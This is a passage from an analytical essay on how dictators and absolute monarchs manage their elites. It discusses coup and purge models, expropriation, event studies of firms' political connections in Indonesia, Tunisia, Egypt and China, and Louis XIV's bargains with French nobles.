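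A ruler's colleagues may also give up on dictatorship. Another of Egorov and Sonin's examples has several politicians who can either compete for office among themselves or call an open election. Office brings a rent and personal satisfaction. In an open election, candidates have to promise the whole rent to voters, so the winner keeps only the satisfaction. With five politicians, a rent of 100 and satisfaction worth 20, a one in five chance at 120 is worth 24. That is more than the 20 from winning an open election, so they keep the contest closed. If the rent falls to 70, the same chance is worth only 18, and each would rather have an open election. Egorov and Sonin connect this with Mexico's move from one-party rule to competitive democracy in the 1990s, when oil prices collapsed. A ruler who kept 30 of the 100 for himself would also leave only 70 to compete for, which would give his colleagues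 the same reason to want elections.

### Able subordinates are easier to bribe

A ruler who takes over a ministry or an oil company needs someone to run it, and the most capable candidate may also be the most dangerous to the ruler. Egorov and Sonin modelled this loyalty-competence trade-off in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), and their survey contains a simpler version of the model.

A ruler faces a threat that may be weak or strong, and he relies on a lieutenant to judge which. A strong threat succeeds only if the lieutenant changes sides. Lieutenants always recognise a strong threat, but they often mistake a weak one for a strong one. More competent lieutenants make this mistake less often. Only a ruler who survives can punish a traitor, so the lieutenant cares how likely the enemy is to win.

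An able lieutenant who thinks the enemy is strong is probably right, so he runs little risk by joining. A poor judge knows that he may be wrong and face punishment. The smallest bribe that will turn a lieutenant is

punishment × (chance the threat is weak / chance it is strong) × share of weak threats he misjudges

With a punishment of 100, this gives:

| Weak threats the lieutenant recognises | Bribe needed if half of threats are weak | Bribe needed if four in five are weak |
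|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 320 |
| 50% | 50 | 200 |
| 90% | 10 | 40 |

An enemy can buy the ablest lieutenant in the table for an eighth of what the least able one costs. A ruler who rarely faces serious threats can more safely employ able people, because everyone expects his enemies to lose. Egorov and Sonin add that propaganda can have the same effect by making the ruler look stronger. A ruler who would lose more by being overthrown has to choose less competent lieutenants.

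Evidence from China fits the trade-off between loyalty and competence. According to the survey, Ying Bai and Titi Zhou found that the Cultural Revolution removed the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre people. Daniel Mattingly studied 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and concluded that the regime favours loyal officers over those with combat experience when it worries more about domestic threats than foreign ones. But Ruixue Jia and her co-authors found that the Communist Party avoided this problem after Mao through job rotation and promotion, so institutions can reduce the trade-off.

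The model is about security advice, and it may not apply to factory managers. If it does, a ruler who centralizes a complicated economy has to choose between able managers whom his enemies can bribe cheaply and loyal ones who will run it badly. He probably loses less by appointing loyal people if most of his income comes from oil. Egorov and Sonin argued in an earlier paper with Guriev that an oil-rich dictator can censor the media and keep power despite losing touch with events, while an oil-poor one needs the information.

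### Leaving the coalition

A general who loses his port may keep his troops and start robbing people for himself. *The economics of the limited access order* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, 2015) centres on this possibility and presents what it calls the first formal model of North, Wallis and Weingast's theory. In the model, a fixed number of identical specialists in violence choose between joining the elite and becoming bandits. The elite agrees on a tax rate that leaves producers enough to keep them working, while bandits take everything within their reach. The two sides compete for control of production, and the elite fights better for its size because it is better organised. Specialists keep changing sides until both occupations pay the same.

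*Understanding the economics of limited access orders* (van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw, 2017) concludes that holding an elite together is harder than North and colleagues assumed, because members have to limit what they take and a warlord outside the coalition doesn't. Productive countries are not safer, because the elite sets lower taxes there and more specialists in violence prefer banditry.

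The model has no ruler, but a simplified version shows what would happen if one took part of the members' income. Leave out competition within the elite and hold the tax rate (t) fixed. Let q be the elite's advantage in fighting, and let m, between 0 and 1, measure how much numbers matter. Incomes are then equal when

elite members per bandit = (t × q)^(1/(1 − m))

If t is one half, q is 4 and m is one half, there are four elite members for every bandit, so 80 of every 100 specialists belong to the elite. If the ruler keeps half of the tax income for himself, members receive only a quarter of what they control, and the number of bandits rises from 20 to 50. He can keep that half without losing members only if the coalition becomes twice as effective at fighting.

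The model probably understates the risk from a powerful general, because it treats specialists as identical, so none of them matters much alone. It may also overstate how easily people leave, since a customs minister can't take the customs service with him.

### When a ruler can safely take more

In these models, a ruler most clearly becomes safer when his own strength grows suddenly, because his partners have no time to respond. The gain is safer still if it comes from outside the coalition, such as from a resource windfall or a foreign ally, because he doesn't have to take it from his partners. Some research is consistent with this. In a bargaining model by the political scientist Robert Powell, the ruler pays off his opponents in bad times and tries to defeat them by force when he has plenty of resources. Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei found that resource windfalls make moderately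 entrenched autocracies markedly more autocratic.

When a ruler's allies can't see the accounts, he can more easily take more in secret, but if he is keeping the bargain, they may wrongly blame him for a bad year. He has a reason to show them the accounts for as long as he depends on them, and to stop once he doesn't. If so, closing a council may be a sign that power has already shifted. Svolik's 2012 book cited China as a country with regular, institutionalised leadership changes. Egorov and Sonin now write that China has abolished its leader's term limits and seems to be moving towards personal rule.

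Division among the elite is less reliable. Distrust between the partners with 3 and 4 protects the ruler from them, but it also stops him from recruiting either one. In the divide-and-rule example, he can recruit one group against the other because he pays it immediately from its neighbour's income. So a ruler who wants to break up a coalition probably does better by giving one partner part of another's fiefdom immediately than by promising a share later.

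None of these models predicts how often rulers succeed, because each depends on strengths, beliefs and degrees of patience that nobody can measure directly. Egorov and Sonin warn against treating a game between a dictator and one subordinate as a description of a real dictatorship. Their survey is dated March 2026, but the newest studies it discusses are from 2022. It cites a 2018 study by Newson and Trebbi of elites in China and sub-Saharan Africa, which finds that power is often balanced between factions that cannot defeat each other, contrary to the usual picture of winner-take-all contests.

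## What cross-country data show about purges, expropriation and survival

The coup models assume that a dictator's allies are his main danger, and Svolik compiled the records that best support this. His count covers authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by something other than natural death or the regime's own rules. For 303 of them he could establish how they lost power:

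| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | 11% |
| He stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Someone assassinated him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, even if no soldiers took part, as when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. His count leaves out rulers who died in office or handed over power under agreed rules, so it doesn't give a dictator's chances of being overthrown. It also doesn't show why the coups happened, since an officer may act because he lost control of a port, because the army lost a war or because he wants to rule.

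### Seizing the old elite's property

Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *If You're Against Them You're With Us*, found that Latin American dictators who expropriated elites tended to stay in power longer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if elites punish rulers who take their property.

Their explanation separates two groups. The launching organisation is the people who helped the dictator take power, often army officers. The pre-existing elite are the people whom the previous regime favoured, such as large landowners. A new dictator's backers have little reason to trust him, especially if he has just betrayed the last leader, and the landowners will offer him money to leave them alone. If he ruins the landowners, he gives up that money and has only his backers to rely on.

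This shows loyalty only if a disloyal ruler would not do the same, and the article's appendix, *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation*, gives the conditions under which he would not. In an invented example, a ruler can get 60 from the old elite, either by seizing their wealth or by leaving them in place and taking payments. If his backers rebel, they succeed half the time.

- A disloyal ruler who spares the old elite shares nothing. His backers rebel, so his 60 is worth only 30 on average.
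- If he seizes the property, his backers think he is loyal and he keeps the 60, but he loses the old elite's support. If that support is worth 40 to him, he is left with 20, so he spares them. His backers can then trust any ruler who does seize the property.
- If the support is worth only 20, seizing leaves him with 40. He then seizes the property too, and his backers learn nothing from it.

The signal also fails if the backers are very strong. If their coups succeed four times in five, sparing the old elite is worth only 12, and even the ruler who would lose 40 prefers to seize, so his backers can't tell whether he is loyal or afraid of them.

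*Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (Albertus, 2015) applies the theory to Peru, where General Juan Velasco Alvarado seized power in 1968. The colonels closest to him came from the provinces, mostly from poor families, and opposed the landowners, who had long influenced the army's budget and training. Velasco and his successor, Francisco Morales Bermúdez, targeted the largest owners and expropriated about 15,000 properties, covering 45 per cent of Peru's agricultural land. They gave the land to workers on the estates, who were best placed to organise against the regime, and left out landless labourers and indigenous communities. They also doubled the size of the military and more than quintupled its funding. Velasco ruled for seven years and Morales Bermúdez for five, whereas most Latin American autocrats between 1935 and 2008 lasted less than two years.

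Peru's landowners were rich, owned newspapers, and had earlier been able to call on the army to overthrow governments they disliked. None of this saved their estates once the officers turned against them, so wealth and connections alone do not restrain a ruler. The officers who could have removed Velasco gained from the seizures and had no reason to stop him. Albertus expects a dictator to leave the old elite alone if it supplied his own backers, as he says it did for Augusto Pinochet in Chile and the Somoza family in Nicaragua. Expropriation would then destroy the dictator's only support and almost certainly end his rule. On this reading, elites can restrain a ruler only while he depends on their support.

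Long rule could also lead to expropriation, since a dictator who lasts ten years has more chances to seize an estate than one who lasts a year. The theory predicts that seizures come early in a dictator's rule, which would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a new dictator who seizes estates in his first year may already be unusually secure.

### When dictators purge their officers

Officers are the partners a ruler has most reason to fear. Many researchers have argued that he purges them when a coup looks likely, but Sudduth (2016) objects in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that doing so may provoke the coup. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, who was abroad. Within 17 hours the army had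 taken the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

In Sudduth's model, officers compare their chance of a successful coup now with their chance later. Suppose their chance is one in five this year and would recover to two in five next year if the ruler left them alone. He can purge enough of them to cut next year's chance to one in five, because they then gain nothing by acting now. If he purges more, they rebel immediately. If their chance would be lower next year even without a purge, he can't safely purge anyone.

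The officers in this model see everything the ruler does, whereas Svolik's ruler gains power because his partners can't see his actions clearly. Sudduth notes that dictators often purge people in public. For example, Kim Jong-un dismissed his uncle, Chang Song-Thaek, at a party meeting.

Sudduth tested the model on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, using news reports and country studies to identify purges of officers and security chiefs. Leaders carried out such purges in 320 of about 3,200 years of rule.

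The first test assumes that another coup is unlikely soon after a successful one, because the success has shown that enough armed people support the new ruler. Rulers who took power by coup were less likely than others to lose it by coup in roughly their first three years, and more likely to purge officers in roughly their first six years. Rulers who took power in other ways faced their highest risk of a coup at the start, and purged least then.

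The second test estimates each ruler's yearly coup risk and compares it with what is normal for his country. Dictators purged less when this risk was above normal, and they were also less likely to remove senior officers. The odds ratio is about 0.0001 for a rise in coup risk from zero to certainty, which works out at about 9 per cent lower odds of a purge for each extra percentage point of risk. One point is a large change, since a typical ruler's risk in the study is below about 2.5 per cent a year.

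Of the studies discussed here, Sudduth's gives the most direct evidence that the threat of a coup holds rulers back. But it covers people with access to armed force, so it may not apply to a businessman who loses a cement monopoly. It may also miss quiet dismissals in closed regimes, and it leaves out North Korea and nine other countries for lack of information.

Sudduth also argues that the results count against Albertus and Menaldo. If new rulers exclude powerful people to prove their loyalty to their backers, those who came to power without a coup should do so early too, but they purge least at the start. Both findings can still be right, because taking land from the old elite is different from dismissing officers.

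*Purging Militaries*, a later study, introduces a larger data set of 1,007 military purges under 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005. Baturo and Olar warn that existing measures can lump purges with reshuffles and overlook milder punishments. These flaws matter for studying fiefdoms, because a ruler can weaken a minister by moving him to another ministry without appearing to purge him.

Matthews, in *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, argues that how a ruler treats the people he removes can change both the risk of a coup and the regime's survival. Rivals he leaves free may return to trouble him, but executing a prominent one can alarm the rest of the elite, according to *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* from Political Violence at a Glance. A purge can also do harm without provoking a coup. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, argues that leaders who fire their top generals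 may be clearing the way to war or damaging their own armies.

### Personal rule and how it ends

The dictators Svolik calls "established" rarely fall to their own allies. A foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz recorded how autocratic regimes broke down between 1946 and 2010, and what followed. In their data, personal dictatorships are more likely than party regimes to end violently and less likely to give way to democracy. A ruler who has removed his rivals is therefore safer from a coup but may face a worse end if he falls.

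Personal rule may also make property less secure after the ruler has gone. *Personalist Property* (2023) found no sign that personal rulers expropriate foreign investors more often than other autocrats do. It also found that when leaders left office because of terminal illness or an accident, the risk of expropriation rose during the succession only if they had ruled personally, perhaps because investors had relied on the ruler's word and nobody else was bound by it. This is only indirect evidence about a ruler's partners, because foreign companies can't stage a coup.

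The clearest statistical evidence linking a well-connected elite to secure property comes from the Panama Papers, a leak of private records on offshore companies. Derpanopoulos used them to map which members of each country's elite owned companies together, in almost all dictatorships between 2002 and 2013. Where these ties were one standard deviation denser (a measure of the usual spread between countries), the risk of expropriation was half a standard deviation lower. He argues that business partners share information about the economy, so they can tell when the ruler has broken his promises and can punish him.

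That is a sizeable difference, but the ties may not be what protects property. People are more willing to own companies together if they already feel safe, and two partners may own an offshore company together without telling each other what they know about the ruler. Still, the finding fits the models in which informed insiders defend each other, and it suggests that a ruler gains by keeping his partners' business interests separate.

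Personal rule has recently spread even to regimes whose elites looked strong enough to prevent it, so elite strength can't be the whole explanation. Most of the data above end between 2003 and 2013, and autocracies have changed since then. Fortune (2026), citing the V-Dem project, reports that there are 92 autocracies and that many are becoming more repressive.

### When the ruler opens the economy

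Insiders can also lose their rents to competition. *Compensating Autocratic Elites* (Kaire 2019) examines what happens when foreign governments and lenders press dictators to liberalise their economies. Across the world's autocracies, liberalisation was associated with more repression where elites could credibly threaten to rebel. Dictators with weak or disorganised elites could liberalise without increasing repression.

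Kaire explains the repression as compensation for elites who lose income. Suppose a minister's family has the only licence to import cement, and a foreign lender insists that the ruler end the monopoly. The family loses its monopoly profits, but the ruler can partly compensate the minister by jailing opponents who threaten his position. Kaire's book, *The Road to Repression* (2025), develops the argument with cases from Southeast Asia, West Africa and Latin America, in which elites want to preserve the status quo and the dictator has to appease them.

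If Kaire is right, elites have reason to resist losing their rents, whether to market competition or to the ruler. But the dictators he describes still liberalised, so strong elites affected what the ruler had to give them in return without stopping the reform. Extending this to centralization is a guess, because the two changes leave a ruler with different resources. Competition destroys much of the cement rent, so he has to find something else to offer. If he seizes the licence, he still has the rent and can pay part of it back to the elites.

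### Seizures that rulers never tried

All this research has a selection problem, because rulers choose when to act. A dictator who expects a coup if he takes a general's companies will probably leave them alone, so the data record no seizure. The recorded seizures then come mostly from rulers who had good reason to think they would survive.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 50 strong rulers and 50 weak ones. Seizing property raises a strong ruler's chance of being overthrown from 5 to 10 per cent, and a weak ruler's from 20 to 60 per cent. All the strong rulers seize property, as do five weak ones who misjudge their position.

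| Rulers | Number | Overthrown | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized property | 55 | 8 | 15% |
| Left it alone | 45 | 9 | 20% |

The rulers who seized property fell less often, even though seizing it made each of them less safe. Researchers could correct for this by comparing equally strong rulers, but a ruler's strength is hard to observe from outside, and the ruler usually knows more about it. This is a serious problem for the finding that expropriation goes with longer rule. It affects Sudduth's results less, because they are partly about the choice itself and show that rulers hold back when they are vulnerable. They still can't show how many of those rulers would have fallen if they had gone ahead.

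Researchers can get around the problem when something other than the ruler determines the timing. A leader's terminal illness determines when a succession happens, and foreign pressure partly determines when a government liberalises, though governments can often choose their lenders. It is much harder to find an outside event that determines when a ruler seizes his own generals' companies.

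## What stock prices and company records reveal about favours from rulers

Economists estimate how much a company's connection to a ruler is worth by studying its share price when he falls ill. Illness threatens the favours he has granted, and nobody chooses when it happens. If investors think a company depends on him, its shares should fall further than others when the news gets out. This method, called an event study, compares share prices just before and just after a piece of news, for companies that the news should affect and companies that it shouldn't.

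Profits are a poorer guide to the value of a ruler's favours. A company with a state-granted monopoly may report ordinary profits because it spends the extra income on keeping the ruler's support. An owner who is good at making powerful friends may also be good at business, so a well-connected company's high profits may not come from favours.

### Suharto's health

In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), the economist Raymond Fisman studied Indonesia under Suharto, who ruled from 1967 to 1998. Power was so centralised that a company's political connections were largely its connections to Suharto. In India, Fisman notes, he would have had to trace each company's ties to many offices.

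Fisman measured dependence using ratings by the Castle Group, a Jakarta consultancy that helped foreign companies find local partners. In early 1996 its consultants scored the 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how far their profits depended on political connections. The groups belonging to Suharto's children and to three of his long-standing allies scored 5. Fisman subtracted one from each score, so his scale runs from 0 to 4. The 25 groups had 79 companies on the stock exchange.

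He then searched news reports and found six episodes between 1995 and 1997 in which rumours about Suharto's health reached the market. In July 1996 the government announced that Suharto was going to Germany for a check-up, and investors heard rumours of a stroke or heart attack. The Jakarta index fell 2.3 per cent that day, according to the blog Bayesian Heresy (2008).

Fisman estimated how much more a company lost in each episode for each extra point of dependence. In July 1996 the figure was 0.95 percentage points, so a company at the top of the scale lost about 3.8 percentage points more than one at the bottom. The more dependent companies did worse in all six episodes, though some of the estimates are weak.

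A worse scare should open a wider gap. Fisman measured how bad each scare was by the fall in the Jakarta index beyond what other Asian markets would have predicted. Combining the six episodes gives a simple rule:

extra loss per point of dependence = 0.19 + 0.28 × percentage fall in the index

| Fall in the index | Extra loss per point | Gap between the top and bottom of the scale |
|---|---|---|
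| 1% | 0.47 | 1.9 points |
| 3% | 1.03 | 4.1 points |
| 20% | 5.79 | 23.2 points |

The last row gives the study's best-known number, an estimate of the full value of a connection. Suharto survived all six scares, so the price changes reflected only a greater chance of losing him. Fisman therefore asked investment bankers in Jakarta in 1997 how far the index would have fallen if Suharto had died suddenly. Based on their most common answer, 20 per cent, connections accounted for nearly a quarter of the value of the most dependent companies, measured relative to the least dependent.

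This extrapolates far beyond the data, as Fisman acknowledges. His full equation also predicts that the least dependent companies would have gained about 6 per cent while the market as a whole fell by 20, which is hard to believe. The 23-point figure could also be too low, since investors may have expected some connections to outlast Suharto. The evidence that dependent companies lost more, especially in the worst scares, is much stronger than the evidence for that figure.

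Fisman tested whether dependent companies were simply riskier and fell further on any bad day. He found no link between dependence and losses in the days after Indonesia floated its currency in 1997 or after sharp falls on the American stock market.

In November 2008 news leaked that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary, and over the next ten trading days companies with personal ties to him gained about 3 per cent more than others. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) reports that adjusting for market risk removes 40 to 50 per cent of this extra gain, and that almost none of it remains when the connected companies are compared with others that respond to the market in the same way.

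Fisman's estimate never had a direct test. When Suharto fell in May 1998, share prices showed no systematic relationship to how much companies depended on him. Fisman points out that the currency had collapsed, there were riots, few shares were trading, and Suharto's successor was his long-time associate B. J. Habibie. These are good reasons to distrust the 1998 prices, but the 23-point estimate still depends on what bankers imagined would happen.

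### Connections in other countries

Faccio (2006), in *Politically Connected Firms*, searched 47 countries for companies whose controlling shareholders or top officers had ties to a parliament or government. She found more of them in more corrupt countries, and the announcement of a new connection raised a company's value.

An earlier draft, Faccio (2002), covers 42 countries. The 532 connected companies made up 2.7 per cent of all listed companies but 7.8 per cent of the world's stock-market value. They had more debt than other companies, and their share of their industry's market value was 6.7 percentage points higher. Across 206 announcements of new connections, share prices rose by only 0.22 per cent on average, which could be chance, but in the more corrupt countries they rose by 1.28 per cent.

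Even the larger gain is far smaller than Fisman's 23 points, partly because the two studies measure different things. Faccio's announcements mostly concern someone gaining a seat in parliament or on a company's board, often in Britain, while Fisman's figure is for losing the ruler himself. Her draft also left out Suharto's companies and many other important cases because the connections began before the available share prices.

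Other research by Faccio examines politicians' sudden deaths since 1973. Companies with headquarters in the dead politician's home town lost 1.7 per cent of their value, and afterwards their sales grew more slowly and they had less access to credit. This suggests that investors were right to expect the deaths to hurt these companies.

In Malaysia, the prime minister dismissed his deputy in September 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, and imposed controls on capital leaving the country. Johnson and Mitton, in *Cronyism and Capital Controls*, found that these moves mainly benefited companies with strong ties to the prime minister. Investors seem to have expected favours to go to his circle, so a ruler who removes a rival can keep granting favours but change who receives them. Connections were only part of what these companies were worth, however. Politically connected companies had lost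 about $60 billion earlier in the crisis, and Johnson and Mitton attribute only about 9 per cent of that loss to weaker connections.

Recent American studies measure political alignment, which is looser than a personal tie. In March 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, moved the power to open investigations from its enforcement director to its politically appointed commissioners, most of them Republican. In *The Market Value of Political Alignment*, Hafeez, Tosun and Eshraghi (2026) classified 766 companies by their chief executives' political donations. In the three days after the change, Republican-leaning companies gained about 0.7 per cent relative to the market, while Democratic-leaning ones hardly moved. The gain was larger for companies with a higher predicted risk of misconduct, which fits the idea that investors expected gentler enforcement.

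Hafeez and colleagues put the gain at $139 million, which is 0.7 per cent of the average company's value. A few very large companies raise that average, so a typical company gained much less than $139 million. Koch and Schiereck, in *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, found a larger gap after the 2024 presidential election, when companies with Republican-leaning chief executives gained 3.5 percentage points more than those with Democratic-leaning ones. An election also changes taxes, tariffs and regulation, so some of that gap may have nothing to do with favours.

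Bitcoin is harder still to interpret. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cryptocurrency Markets Reveal the Price of Political Patronage* (2025), the economist Paul Krugman blamed Bitcoin's 20 per cent fall in October 2025 on threats to Donald Trump's political standing. He may be right, but there is no politically unconnected company to compare Bitcoin with.

Political connections can also lower a company's value. Do, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied close elections to the American Congress and found that when a politician won, companies run by his former classmates lost 3.2 per cent of their value within a week. They attribute this to closer scrutiny in higher office, which makes favours harder to give. Few rulers in this report face a press that could scrutinise them this closely.

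### The books of ruling families

Share prices exist only for listed companies, and they reflect what investors believe. Company records can show what firms connected to the ruler earned, but only if someone knows which firms those are.

After an uprising overthrew Tunisia's President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in January 2011, the new authorities confiscated his extended family's businesses, which gave researchers a list of connected firms. The World Bank's *All in the Family, State Capture in Tunisia* (2014) reports that the 220 confiscated firms provided less than 1 per cent of jobs but took 21 per cent of all private-sector profits in 2010. Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora (2017) found in *All in the family* that connected firms also had outsized shares of output and employment, especially in sectors where businesses needed official permission or the law restricted foreign investors.

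Part of this advantage came from choosing the most profitable sectors, so a licence didn't create all of the profit. The family's 21 per cent share of private profits came to $233 million, a little over half a per cent of national income. The family therefore controlled only a small part of the economy, and these figures don't show how the rest of Ben Ali's supporters were rewarded.

In *Pyramid Capitalism*, Diwan, Keefer and Schiffbauer (2015) identified 469 politically connected firms in Egypt under Hosni Mubarak, who ruled from 1981 to 2011. They found that these firms were more likely than other firms to benefit from trade protection, energy subsidies, access to land and favourable enforcement of regulations. In the version published in 2018, Diwan and colleagues conclude that these privileges account for the connected firms' higher profits.

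Diwan and colleagues also estimated how the favours affected other people. A change of policy in the early 2000s let connected businessmen expand into sectors where they had not been active before. According to the 2016 version of *Pyramid Capitalism*, jobs grew more slowly in the sectors they entered between 1996 and 2006 than in those they did not. Diwan and colleagues describe the evidence that their entry caused the slowdown as ample but not definitive. If it did, other Egyptians missed out on jobs because supporters were rewarded with new sectors, and the connected firms' share prices and profits would not show that loss.

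### Cheap land in China

Chinese land sales come closest to showing both what a favoured firm gains and what the official gets in return. Local governments are the only sellers and must report each sale to a national database. *Busting the "Princelings"* (Chen and Kung, 2019) used records of over a million sales between 2004 and 2016. It found that firms linked to relatives of members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, paid 55 to 60 per cent less than other buyers. The provincial party secretaries who gave these "princeling" firms discounts were 23.4 per cent more likely to be promoted to national leadership.

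In *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, Manso (2025) found that nearly a third of the rows in Chen and Kung's data were exact copies of others, including about half of the princeling sales. Some copies were genuine records of identical neighbouring plots, but many counted one sale more than once. Removing the copies lowered the estimated discount for nearby plots only from 57 to 55 per cent. The claim that princeling firms bought more land is much less secure. Chen and Kung had mislabelled the area measure they used, and when Manso used the one they had described, the estimated effect was positive in some tests and negative in others.

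After Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012, he launched a campaign against corruption. The figures below are based on Manso's estimates without the copies and cover plots within 500 metres of a princeling purchase.

| What changed | Discount without the change | Discount with it |
|---|---|---|
| The sale took place after 2012 | 60% | 46% |
| Central inspectors had targeted the province | 56% | 14% |
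| Xi had appointed the province's party secretary | 59% | 27% |

Inspections before 2012 made no clear difference, so inspectors alone weren't enough. Perhaps inspections worked under Xi because local officials believed he was serious. Chen and Kung's result on promotions gives another reason, which is that officials had sold land cheaply to advance their careers and Xi changed the grounds for promotion.

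Throughout this period only the state could sell land, so Xi could cut the discount without seizing anything. He took back part of the power to decide who got land cheaply. But a discount of 46 per cent is still large, and the buyers after 2012 may have been those whose relatives had least to fear from Xi.

Princeling firms kept their discount after the relative who connected them had retired. In Indonesia, investors behaved as if connections to Suharto might lose their value when he died. In China, the party seems to have kept honouring connections, so these families had less reason to fear a change of leader. Under the selectorate formula, a ruler must therefore give them more to keep their support.

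### What the ruler gets back

An event study measures what a favour is worth to a company's shareholders after the company has paid for it. The ruler's gain from taking the favour away can be quite different. Suppose an import monopoly earns 100 a year. The company pays 30 to the ruler's family and spends 20 keeping open a factory that the ruler wants open, which leaves 50 for shareholders. An event study could at best measure the value of that 50.

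If the ruler seizes the monopoly and a manager he appoints earns the full 100, the ruler can still pay for the factory and has 50 more than before. If the manager earns only 60, the ruler has 10 more, and he has lost a supporter. His gain is

what the new manager earns − what the owner already gave him − the cost of replacing the owner's support

The share price equals this gain only if the new manager is as good as the old owner and the owner's support was worth nothing.

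Researchers know least about the last two terms. Faccio's draft cites reports that connected firms in the Philippines could easily get licences for a fee of 10 per cent. *Does Democratization Promote Competition?* cites estimates that Suharto's family amassed $15 billion to $35 billion in 31 years, an average of roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion a year. These estimates don't distinguish between payments from favoured businessmen and the profits of the family's own companies. In China, the return for cheap land was a promotion, which has no price. No study here measures how much support a ruler lost by withdrawing a favour.

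Companies may lose market value when a government takes more control of them. In Argentina, companies in which the government could appoint at least one director lost 23 to 40 per cent of their market value compared with companies where it had neither shares nor that right, according to ESCP's *When political connections actually harm firm value*. Investors probably expected those directors to put the government's interests ahead of other shareholders'. Some of the loss may therefore have been a transfer to the government, so the fall in price doesn't show how much was waste.

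Fisman's method measures a favoured businessman's stake in the ruler's survival, which the argument about elite bargains relies on. The Jakarta share prices show that investors priced in the kind of dependence that North, Wallis and Weingast described. But a businessman with a quarter of his fortune at risk may move his money abroad instead of defending the ruler.

Company data also leave out the people a ruler has most reason to fear. A general's control of a port has no share price, and neither did the flats, cars and special shops that Soviet officials enjoyed. When rulers in Saudi Arabia and Russia took assets from their elites, the holders' reactions were better evidence of the bargain than any valuation could be.

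## How absolute monarchs tamed their nobles

A great noble was harder to control than a favoured businessman, because he had his own land, tenants, fortresses and armed followers. He often also governed a province in the king's name. Between 1610 and 1661 France went through noble revolts, popular uprisings and sporadic civil wars, according to *Absolutism and class*, a chapter of the historian William Beik's book on the southern province of Languedoc. During the Fronde, a series of revolts from 1648 to 1653, the young Louis XIV had to flee Paris. After he began to rule in person in 1661, no great noble led an army against him. Historians disagree about how far he broke the nobles' power and how far he paid them for their loyalty.

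### Competing for favour at Versailles

The best-known account of how Louis subdued the nobles is *The Court Society* (1969), in which the sociologist Norbert Elias argued that life at court made them compete with one another instead of with the king. Louis could raise or lower a courtier's standing with small gestures, such as choosing who held the candlestick while the king undressed for bed. Louis gave military commands, pensions and church posts to people he saw at court, so a noble who stayed on his estates lost his chance of them. Courtiers also had to dress, build and entertain as their rank required. When this cost more than their land brought in, they needed the king's money.

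Elias thought the king also gained from the rivalry between the old nobility and the rich commoners who staffed his law courts and treasury. Each group feared the other too much to join it against him, much like the partners with strengths of 3 and 4 in the coup model.

The historian Jeroen Duindam rejects much of this in *Myths of Power* (1995). Only a few thousand of France's well over a hundred thousand nobles lived at court, so ceremony at Versailles cannot explain why the rest stopped rebelling. Duindam also objects that Elias relied heavily on the memoirs of the duke of Saint-Simon, a courtier with grievances against Louis. In his view, the great families benefited from the court. They held senior posts in the royal household for generations and used their access to the king to find positions for relatives and clients.

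The career of the prince of Condé supports Duindam's account. Condé led troops against the crown during the Fronde and then fought for Spain. Louis pardoned him in 1659 and later gave him command of French armies. His family governed Burgundy for the king until the Revolution of 1789. Condé got back his income, his province and his influence over appointments, but he no longer had an army of his own. Elias more convincingly explains why the nobles who did live at court competed instead of conspiring.

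### Tax money in Languedoc

Languedoc had its own assembly, the Estates, which bargained with the king over taxes. In *Absolutism and Society in Seventeenth-Century France* (1985), Beik traced the tax money and found that a considerable part of it stayed with the province's leading families. Financiers took commissions for collecting it, notables received interest on loans to the province, judges drew salaries, and the governor, bishops and nobles received payments too.

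Louis protected these incomes, and he consulted the notables about projects that added to their prestige. For example, the Estates helped pay for the Canal du Midi, which linked Toulouse to the Mediterranean. According to *Collaborating with the king*, a later chapter of Beik's book, the province's governing bodies were praising the "wonderful order" of the king's finances by the 1670s.

*The Absolutism of Louis XIV as Social Collaboration* (Beik 2005) describes how historians came to see compromise, negotiation and shared resources in the king's relations with his nobles. On this view, Louis succeeded because he offered the nobles a safer income than they could get by rebelling. An older view, going back to Alexis de Tocqueville in the nineteenth century, was that the monarchy shut nobles out of government and ruled through its own officials.

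Languedoc's bargain fits North, Wallis and Weingast's theory of rent-sharing well, but much of France had no Estates, and there the king's officials assessed taxes directly. John Hurt's *Louis XIV and the Parlements* (2002) argues that Louis coerced the high courts much more than the collaboration view suggests. Both accounts can be right, because a king can force one group to pay while sharing revenue with another.

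### Offices bought from the crown

French kings also raised money by selling government posts, a practice called venality. A buyer became a judge or tax official, drew a salary and could resell the post. From 1604 he could secure it for his heirs by paying the crown a yearly fee of one-sixtieth of its value. In 1665 the finance minister, Jean-Baptiste Colbert, surveyed the posts and counted about 46,000. Their market value was about 419 million livres, several times the crown's yearly revenue.

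Selling an office worked like taking out a loan. Suppose a judge had paid the crown 10,000 livres for a post with a salary of 400 livres a year. To abolish the post without cheating him, the crown had to repay the 10,000 livres, and it would need 25 years of saved salary to recover the money.

The crown tried a cheaper method in 1648, when it needed money for its war with Spain. It offered to renew the inheritance scheme only if office-holders gave up four years' salary. It tried to divide the courts by exempting the judges of the Parlement of Paris, the most powerful law court, but they joined the other courts in protest anyway, and the dispute grew into the Fronde. The exempted judges probably expected to be next. They also met every day, which made it easy to organise.

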